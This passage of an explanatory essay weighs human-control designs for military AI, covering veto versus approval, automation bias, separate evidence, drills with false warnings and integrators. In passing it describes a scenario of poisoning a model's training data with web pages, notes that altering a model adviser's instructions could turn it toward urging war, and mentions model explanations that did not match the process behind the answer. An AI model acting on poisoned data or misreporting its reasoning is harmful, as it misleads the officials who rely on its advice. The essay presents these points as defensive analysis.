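There are some signs of change, though states are still far from agreeing a rule. The Seoul Blueprint lists miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI, and it refers to the UN Charter, which governs the decision to use force. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. His report of June 2025 includes recommendations from the research project that Erskine leads.

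Existing law may already require some checks. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions obliges states that have joined it to review whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Müller and colleagues argue that this duty should cover systems that help decide whether to go to war. They admit that such reviews would be difficult because nobody can fully predict what the systems will do. It is also unclear whether a state that reports an act of self-defence to the UN Security Council must disclose that it acted on a machine's advice.

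### Comparing the designs

"Human control" can describe several quite different arrangements. Each makes one kind of mistake less likely and usually makes another more likely.

| Design | Mistake it reduces | Mistake it adds or increases |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | A real attack goes unanswered because leaders are dead or undecided | Any convincing false alarm leads to an attack |
| Human approval | The machine attacks on a false alarm | Nobody responds to a real attack because the person freezes or disbelieves it |
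| Human veto | Nobody responds because the person freezes | The machine attacks on a false alarm while the person hesitates |
| A machine that can only object | Leaders talk themselves into a bad war | Leaders give up a justified use of force, or learn to ignore the machine |
| Two people who must agree | One person's error or anger starts a war | One person blocks a justified response, or each relies on the other to check |
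| Separate data for person and machine | One fault misleads both | Conflicting evidence causes delay |
| Longer decision time | Leaders act before evidence of a mistake arrives | A real attack does more damage while they wait |
| Practice with wrong advice | People approve warnings without checking | People distrust true warnings, or mistake a drill for an attack |

A state can combine most of these designs. It could require two officers to approve a response, give them their own sensor data and train them with false warnings. But the mistakes each design adds can also combine, since two officers comparing two sets of data will need more time than one officer looking at one screen.

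### Approval, veto and doing nothing

The more often people freeze, the more it matters whether a system needs their approval or only gives them a veto. Suppose an officer is too shocked or confused to decide in 20 per cent of alarms. When she does decide, she approves firing in 5 per cent of false alarms and 90 per cent of real ones. If the system needs her approval, it will fire in 4 per cent of false alarms (0.8 × 0.05) and 72 per cent of real ones (0.8 × 0.9). If it fires unless she stops it, the figures rise to 24 and 92 per cent, because it also fires whenever she freezes.

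The veto arrangement therefore responds to an extra 20 per cent of both false and real alarms. This is a terrible trade-off for nuclear warning in peacetime, when almost every alarm is false. It may be a good one for a warship already under missile attack, provided the system only shoots down the missiles.

A veto also works only if someone is willing to use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) repeats the writer Peter Singer's account of the Patriot crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003. In his account, the soldiers could have overruled the system but did not want to, because they considered its judgement faster and better than their own. The British inquiry's findings about their training help explain this reluctance.

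Approval has a similar weakness. French and Lindsay describe a 1992 NASA simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down one engine, although the ordinary instruments showed that the other was more badly damaged. Three-quarters of the crews with the automated checklist shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews with the automated checklist also discussed less information before acting.

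People may also miss problems that an automated aid does not flag. In a later simulator study by the psychologist Linda Skitka, people without an aid noticed 97 per cent of certain faults. People whose aid failed to report those faults noticed only 59 per cent, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and the other instruments could not. Officers who wait for an early-warning system's alarm may likewise stop looking for attacks it has not detected. Asking them to approve its alarms would not solve this, because they would also need the duty and the time to watch the sensors themselves.

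For states that allow automatic responses, Müller and colleagues suggest "action rate limiters", which slow the exchange when two countries' systems are reacting to each other. For example, a naval drone might be allowed to fire back once and then have to withdraw until a commander gives further orders. This would prevent many rounds of fire before anyone has read the first report. The first shot could still be a mistake, and an enemy who knew about the limit could attack again while the drone was waiting.

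### Advice that argues against force

French and Lindsay propose using AI as a second voice that urges restraint. They base the idea partly on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. In other versions, participants were more likely to disobey when another person objected.

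French and Lindsay give the example of Haditha, Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005 after a bomb killed a member of their unit. According to an analysis they cite, the Marines overlooked signs that a civilian car was harmless, including that it sat too high on its wheels to be carrying heavy explosives. An AI system might have reported these signs in neutral terms, or reminded the Marines that they could fire only if fired upon.

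A cabinet could use a similar system to challenge its plans for war. The system might flag a forecast of quick victory that lacks evidence, or the absence of any discussion of how the war would end. If Kahneman and Renshon are right that leaders find hawks too persuasive, a system biased against hawkish arguments could partly correct the error. Because it could only raise objections, it could not start a war by mistake. Leaders would probably accept it more readily than a machine with a formal veto.

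But a software adviser that nearly always objects is not very informative. If it opposes 95 of every 100 proposed uses of force, ministers will soon expect the objection and stop reading it. A leader who ignores his own analysts will probably ignore software too. The software might still leave a record of its objection for a later inquiry, but a leader who foresaw this could switch it off.

The machine may also produce bad arguments. Language models tend to give different answers when the wording changes, so a government would have to test the adviser with many versions of the same crisis. Someone would also have to protect the adviser's instructions, because a few extra words might make it argue for war instead of against it.

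### One option or several

French and Lindsay mainly propose that military AI should generate options and never make the decision. They insist that it always offer more than one option, because a single one would sound like an order from an authority. A list might also help people under stress, who tend to concentrate on one threat or believe they have only two choices.

The philosopher Karina Vold makes a more general case for AI that supports commanders. As Erskine and Miller summarise it, she thinks such systems could narrow down and rank possible courses of action, help commanders picture a situation, and reduce the effects of tiredness and strong emotion. She cautions that identifying possible benefits is not the same as recommending the technology.

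Vold's first suggestion is to have the machine save time by reducing the number of plans that the staff develop, whereas French and Lindsay want it to widen a commander's view. Commanders need this help, because when time is very short, US Army guidance allows them to have their staff prepare only one plan, which they usually choose by experience and intuition. A program that compared terrain, weather, forces and civilian risks might find a plan they had missed.

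A ranked list of plans is close to a single recommendation. If the screen gives the first plan a score of 91 and the second a score of 64, a tired commander will probably choose the first. The list can also leave out the most important option. For example, it might show a prime minister three ways to bomb a neighbouring country but omit the possibility of asking an ally to mediate.

To reduce deference, the program could evaluate many plans and show officials a few of them unranked, always including at least one that does not use force. Officials could also ask why it left out the others. French and Lindsay report no experiment comparing one option with several, so it is not known how much a longer list would help.

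Vold's suggestion about tiredness is less risky because it gives leaders information about themselves instead of about the enemy. On the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush's advisers met with eyes swollen from lack of sleep. A watch that measured sleep and heart rate might have shown them that they were in no condition to make decisions, but it could not have made them rest. A foreign spy agency would also want to know when a president was exhausted. Requiring tired officials to hand over to a deputy would achieve much of the same result without collecting the data.

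### Separate evidence

The US Naval Academy's courses on navigating by the stars illustrate why separate evidence helps. The Academy dropped them because ships had satellite navigation, then brought them back after hearing from the fleet. French and Lindsay explain that officers with this skill can carry on if an enemy jams the satellites, and can recognise when the electronic system is wrong. Clouds can hide the stars but don't affect the satellite signal, so the two methods are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

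Early warning could follow the same principle. The officer who reviews a satellite alarm might receive radar data through a separate line, with software from a different supplier. She could record her own conclusion before seeing the machine's. This would prevent her from fitting her reading to an answer she already knew, though it would not make her better at reading the radar.

Language models make it harder to establish that systems are independent of one another. Müller and colleagues imagine an enemy creating millions of web pages containing the sentence "never attack country X", so that developers unknowingly include them in a model's training data. If several intelligence agencies used versions of that model, all their systems might underestimate the same threat. Their agreement would look reassuring, but it would mostly be a result of having the same supplier.

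Müller and colleagues propose a separate program that compares the model's advice with military, political and legal doctrine and reports any conflict. They also want staff to check whether a model's explanation matches the process that produced its answer, because developers have found cases where it did not. These checks could catch an unlawful recommendation or a misleading explanation, but they would not detect a false report of troop movements that led to a lawful and well-explained conclusion. Detecting a false report would require another source of information about the troops.

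### More time and a second signature

Giving people more time makes every other human check more useful. In a nuclear crisis, states would gain the most time by giving up launch under attack and waiting for confirmed nuclear explosions before retaliating. This would rule out almost all the false alarms described earlier, because an ordinary computer fault cannot cause a confirmed explosion.

The risk of waiting is that a real attack might destroy missiles on the ground before anyone could use them. Suppose a country has 400 warheads in silos and 600 on submarines at sea. If it waits and loses every silo, it still has 600 warheads with which to retaliate, so its threat remains very strong. A country that keeps all its missiles in known silos would be taking a much greater risk, and would first have to hide or protect some of them.

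AI could make waiting harder even if it has no part in the launch decision. Erskine and Miller point out that better sensors might help an enemy track submarines and mobile missiles, and that cyber attacks might disrupt launch orders. They do not expect AI to make a successful disarming strike possible in the foreseeable future. But leaders who merely feared that their submarines were no longer hidden might fire early. The promises of human control would not prevent this, because a human would still be making the decision.

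Requiring two people to agree to a launch would provide a different safeguard. The United States applies such a rule to launch crews but not to the president. If a second official had to approve, an angry or deluded president could not start a nuclear war alone. But an enemy could then prevent retaliation by killing either of them. A government could reduce that danger by requiring the second approval only until a nuclear weapon had exploded on its territory, after which one surviving leader could act alone.

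The second official would also need some independence, since a defence secretary whom the president can dismiss during the meeting is a weak check. Müller and colleagues likewise recommend several independent human verifications before any attack based on an AI system's advice, but officials who all depend on the same leader for their jobs may not be independent in practice.

### Practising with wrong advice

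A government cannot know whether its officers check warnings unless it tests the officers. The most direct test is to send them false warnings during exercises and count how many they accept. The exercises should also include simulated attacks with accurate warnings, because otherwise an officer who rejected every warning would get a perfect score.

Such tests can be informative without taking many years. If an officer accepts 5 per cent of false warnings, she has about a 5 per cent chance of correctly rejecting 60 in a row (0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.046). An officer who rejected all 60 would therefore probably have an error rate below 5 per cent, at least in exercises. Finding out whether two officers make mistakes on the same warnings would take more tests, but would help show whether the second officer added protection.

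Practice might also keep people from becoming less attentive when a machine is reliable, because those who regularly encounter planted mistakes have a reason to keep checking. No study has yet shown that this works for officers handling nuclear warnings.

Officers in an exercise may be calmer because they know the warning is probably a test. Hiding the test from them would be more realistic but far more dangerous, because they might react as American forces did to stray test data in November 1979. Training systems should therefore be physically separate from the equipment that can alert real forces. Officers also need to know afterwards which warnings were planted, or they may lose trust in a system that was working properly.

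### Institutions and the people who connect the system

Most of these safeguards depend on the organisation that uses the machine. Yee-Kuang Heng, of the University of Tokyo, proposes that governments reduce automation bias in decisions about force by educating officials about AI, making sure that somebody challenges the group's assumptions, and using institutions that keep records of their decisions and have links to other agencies and foreign partners.

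Education could help officials recognise when a system is being used for a task it cannot do reliably. Organised challenge matters more when a leader already knows what he wants, because ordinary advisers may keep quiet. A government might appoint one official to argue that the system is wrong, and rotate the job so that no one person becomes known for disagreeing. Foreign partners can also offer another view, provided their intelligence comes from a different source.

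Heng's proposals would help a leader who listens to objections, as Kennedy did, more than one who overrides them. An institution can ensure that a leader hears an objection, but it can't make him act on it unless the law gives somebody else a say in the decision.

Müller and colleagues focus on what they call integrators, the people who connect a system's developers with its users. They include project managers, engineers, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines. Integrators have to explain each group's needs and limits to the other, because developers may know little about war and ministers little about software.

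In 2025 senior American officials used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss a coming attack on Yemen. The app's encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored a journalist's number under the wrong name, and the journalist was mistakenly added to the group and read the discussion. Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have noticed the danger of holding such a conversation on an ordinary phone that updates contacts automatically.

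They set out ten areas for integrators to consider, from the choice of training data to emergency plans. Their first question is whether anyone should use the system at all. Their example is a government that wants to use an ordinary commercial language model for advice about war. The integrator might recommend building a special model or keeping the existing human procedure instead. If the government went ahead, the integrator would record the model's inputs and outputs, teach officials its limits and provide a way to shut it down everywhere at once.

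Some of the emergency measures create new dangers. Müller and colleagues suggest fitting weapons with a way to disarm or destroy them after launch, which could save millions of lives if a warning proved false. But an enemy who learned the codes could disable a real retaliation, and one who believed it could do so might be more willing to attack. A shutdown switch for software that only gives advice is much easier to justify, because officials can carry on without the advice.

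The larger problem is that integrators usually have less power than the people they advise. A minister can overrule them, dismiss them or secretly use the public version of the same model at home. Müller and colleagues recommend better training, contracts and status, and they warn against making the approved system so awkward to use that officials avoid it. They also note that nobody can test whether a different decision about war would have turned out better. Even good integrators may therefore struggle to prove that a system's advice was bad.

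### When delay loses wars

The usual objection to all these checks is that the faster side wins. The best-known version comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than his opponent can keep the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

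French and Lindsay reply that critics of the idea think it suits air combat much better than, say, fighting in a city, where people at many levels of command make decisions at the same time and a quick mistake may be worse than a slow answer. They also doubt that being first to adopt a military technology ensures victory. Germany flew the first jet fighters in the Second World War but still lost. An early submarine failed in the American War of Independence, although submarines later became very important. They recommend researching military AI, and ways to defeat it, without rushing it into service.

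The historical examples show that speed is not enough to win, but a slow human decision can still lead to deaths. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and a cyber attack can spread through a power network before an official has joined a call. In such cases, a machine can often respond purely defensively, by destroying the missile or disconnecting the network, without attacking anything in another country.

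The argument is much weaker for a government considering whether to start a war. If Trump had taken another two weeks to decide whether to attack Iran, no missile would have hit Washington in the meantime. Waiting can sacrifice surprise, and occasionally it lets an enemy prepare or attack first. But while a government assembles an invasion force, it can ask a second group of analysts whether the invasion will work.

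The objection is hardest to judge for a small country whose neighbour could seize the capital within a day. Its government may reasonably let automated defences fire at tanks and missiles that have crossed the border, but require a minister's approval for any strike on the other side. The neighbour could exploit that limit by shelling the country from its own side of the border. The government would therefore have to decide in advance how many casualties it would accept while trying to reach the minister, and whether reducing that number was worth the risk of a machine starting a war over a stray shell.
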